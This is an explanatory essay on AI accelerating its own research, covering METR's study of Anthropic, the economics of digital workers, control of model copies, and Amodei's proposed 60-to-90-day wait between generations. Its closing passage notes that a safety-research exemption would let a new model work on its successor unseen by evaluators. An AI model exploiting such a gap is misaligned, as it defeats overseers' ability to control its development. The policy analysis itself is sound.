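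One reply to the objection is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they can think harder about which ideas are worth testing and try them at a small scale first. Another is that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also make the leading model more powerful for a given amount of computing, so an experiment that has to keep up with the leading model needs no less computing than before.

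The first reply is stronger, especially if AI researchers become better than people at predicting from a small experiment how a large model will behave. If they can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of the leading model, they can do a thousand times as many experiments. This advantage would loosen the limit in the long run only if it kept growing. Nobody has measured whether AI has such an advantage.

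Experiments are only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists three others: human labour for the parts of research that agents can't do, chips to run the agents, and chips to train the next model.

### What AI has done for AI research so far

The best evidence of a feedback loop comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

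METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version. The finding applies only to tasks that are easy to measure.

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such estimates are often too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain. Still, one would expect the difference between 12 and 1.9 if researchers spend much of their time waiting for something other than their own work.

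METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. However, Anthropic had plenty of new chips, and its spending on computing for research, training and internal use grew roughly fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Its experience therefore provides little evidence about a loop that runs on a fixed number of chips.

People also still direct the research at Anthropic. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents working alone can now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but such tasks are narrow.

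In a broader test, researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

If no copy can yet do good open-ended research, a million copies won't help much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this. In its model, better AI technology lets each chip do more research work and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks all depend on one another, so the ones left to humans hold back the rest. For the next few years, improving the copies may therefore matter more to AI research than adding more of them.

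### From more workers to more growth

In the wider economy, labour is normally the input that grows slowly. A company can build a second factory in a year or two, but if it can't find more workers, the second factory adds much less than the first. Chips that do the work of people remove this limit, because companies can spend the income from their output on more chips, which then produce more output.

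Epoch AI's *GATE* models this process by combining accounts of how computing power produces better AI and which tasks AI automates with a model of economic growth. In the growth model, people decide how much to invest, and investing quickly costs extra. Users can change the assumptions, so *GATE* is better suited to comparing scenarios than to predicting a single growth rate.

A simpler calculation shows the scale. The middle projection of 21 million workers is about 0.6% of the 3.6 billion people who have jobs. Suppose the number doubles every year after 2027, each digital worker produces as much as an average person, and labour earns 60% of all income. The digital workers would add roughly this much to world output each year:

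| Year | Digital workers at year's end | Added growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 42 million | 0.35% |
| 2029 | 84 million | 0.7% |
| 2030 | 168 million | 1.4% |
| 2031 | 336 million | 2.6% |

The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year, so the digital workers would nearly double its growth rate by 2031. They would outnumber human workers in 2035, or in late 2038 if their number grew only 1.6-fold a year, which is closer to what flat spending on chips would allow.

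The calculation ignores workers' skills, and it could be too low if AI replaced mainly well-paid specialists. But its biggest flaw is that it treats all work as interchangeable, when people still have to lay bricks, nurse patients and drive most lorries. Suppose that half of all work is physical, that AI can do none of it, and that the two halves substitute for each other as poorly as in the second row of the earlier table (σ = 0.5). Even unlimited AI labour would then only double world output. This one-time gain would equal about 23 years of ordinary growth, but it wouldn't keep growth high permanently. Robots that could do the physical half would remove this limit.

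Adoption has also been slow. The AI industry's annual revenue of $345 billion is only about 0.3% of world output, and recent revenue growth seems to come mostly from existing customers. A hospital or a ministry has to change how it works before it can use a thousand agents, and more chips don't speed up that change.

Labour on this scale would probably add only a little to the world economy by the end of 2027, even if it had already changed AI research a great deal.

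### What a digital worker costs

Each H100e did a surprising amount of work in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. OpenAI's 7 million digital workers ran on about 480,000 H100e, which is 15 workers for every single H100e, not every thousand. At the $1.95 an hour that Anthropic paid in 2024, the chips for one worker cost:

$1.95 × 24 ÷ 15 ≈ $3 a day

Customers pay much more than that, and people cost more still:

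| Eight hours of work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Chips to run GPT-5, 2025 | $3 |
| GPT-5 at the price customers paid | $27 |
| An agent in OpenAI's research organization, 2026 | $190 |
| A freelancer on a typical Remote Labor Index project | $140 |
| A contributor to METR's model-training contest | $1,250 |

The third row counts eight hours of an agent's running time, whether or not the agent succeeds. Failed attempts also mean that AI labour saves less money than the table suggests. In the earlier example from the Remote Labor Index, people still spend 7.8 hours on a $200 project that would otherwise take them 11.5. Their time costs about $135 at the same hourly pay, and an agent at GPT-5's price adds $39, so the client pays $174 and saves 13%. At $190 per agent-workday, the agent alone would cost $273, and hiring the freelancer would be cheaper.

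As agents become more reliable, the supply of chips will have more influence on the price. Suppose copies could fully replace that freelancer but there were too few of them to go round. Clients would bid up the price until a copy cost about as much as the freelancer. An H100e would then rent for:

$140 × 15 ÷ 24 ≈ $88 an hour

A rent of $88 is 45 times what Anthropic paid. Rents rose about 30% in early 2026 but are still far below $88, so either Epoch AI's estimate of workers per chip is far too high or the copies are much less useful than the people they supposedly replace, and probably both are true to some extent.

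Better algorithms can raise the rent of a chip while lowering the cost of each task, because the chip does more valuable work every hour. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks compute prices might be trending upward for this reason.

A shortage of chips protects the wages of people whose work AI can do. While copies are scarce, a copy costs nearly as much as a person, and the owners of the chips collect the profit. Once copies are plentiful, competition pushes their price towards the cost of running them, which at 2025 costs could be a few dollars a day. Few employers would then pay a person much more than that for the same work. Wages could rise for work that AI can't do, since cheap design or planning makes each builder more productive, but many people would be trying to move into those jobs at the same time.

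### Who would direct the copies

The leading AI developers used less than 40% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share is growing. If OpenAI and Anthropic reach the sizes forecast for 2027, they would together have about 29%. Customers decide what many of the copies work on, but developers decide who gets access, to which model and at what price.

At first, only the developer can also run copies of its best models. METR's data included three Anthropic models more capable than any the public had seen, and Anthropic was already using such models for its own research. In Dean's forecast, the leading company cuts the share of its compute that serves outside customers to 13%.

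An ordinary company with three million employees depends on their cooperation, because they can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or leave for a competitor. Copies of a model would do none of this unless their training led them to, so a handful of executives could direct more labour than any employer in history with almost no other people involved. Outsiders could still limit them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a supplier such as SpaceX could take capacity back, and a government could order a site to shut down. Karnofsky worried that at some point nobody would be directing the copies.

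David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, says that OpenAI and Anthropic hold a "duopoly on frontier intelligence". According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued in September that the two companies can therefore slow down on their own if they find their unreleased models frightening, without new laws or an exemption from antitrust rules.

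### A waiting period between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, more powerful model to help develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep this feedback loop from growing out of control and give people time to study each model.

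His outline also includes risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block a model. He wants legislation because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Anthropic already has a shorter rule. A model that advances the frontier may not work on future models for 14 days after training, except for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

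The longer wait would matter a great deal at Anthropic's recent speed. The company finished training three internal models between July and October, so by the time one was allowed to help with research, its successor might already exist. In the earlier example with *r* at 2, a 90-day halt after each of the first four doublings would lengthen the total from 17 months to 29. The real effect would be smaller because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

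Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies write to burden their competitors. He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build small custom models can't. This criticism applies more to the tests and assessments than to the wait, which would mainly affect companies at the frontier. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader that waited 60 to 90 days alone could lose most of its advantage. That is the best answer to Sacks's suggestion that the labs simply go ahead with the plan.

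Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off. The law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, but he also says it is rarely more than six to 12 months, and waiting after every generation would use up some of it.

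Other critics consider the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. Amodei rejects a ban or a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build such AI first and believes companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why he believes that. Mowshowitz supports the required tests and risk reports but doubts they would be effective, since a company could follow the rules as written and ignore their purpose.

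A waiting period would be hard to enforce for a similar reason. If the law exempted safety research, as Anthropic's own rule does, the new model could start on that research immediately, using the same chips and often the same methods as work on the next model. An evaluator inside the company would have to tell the two kinds of work apart across thousands of copies.
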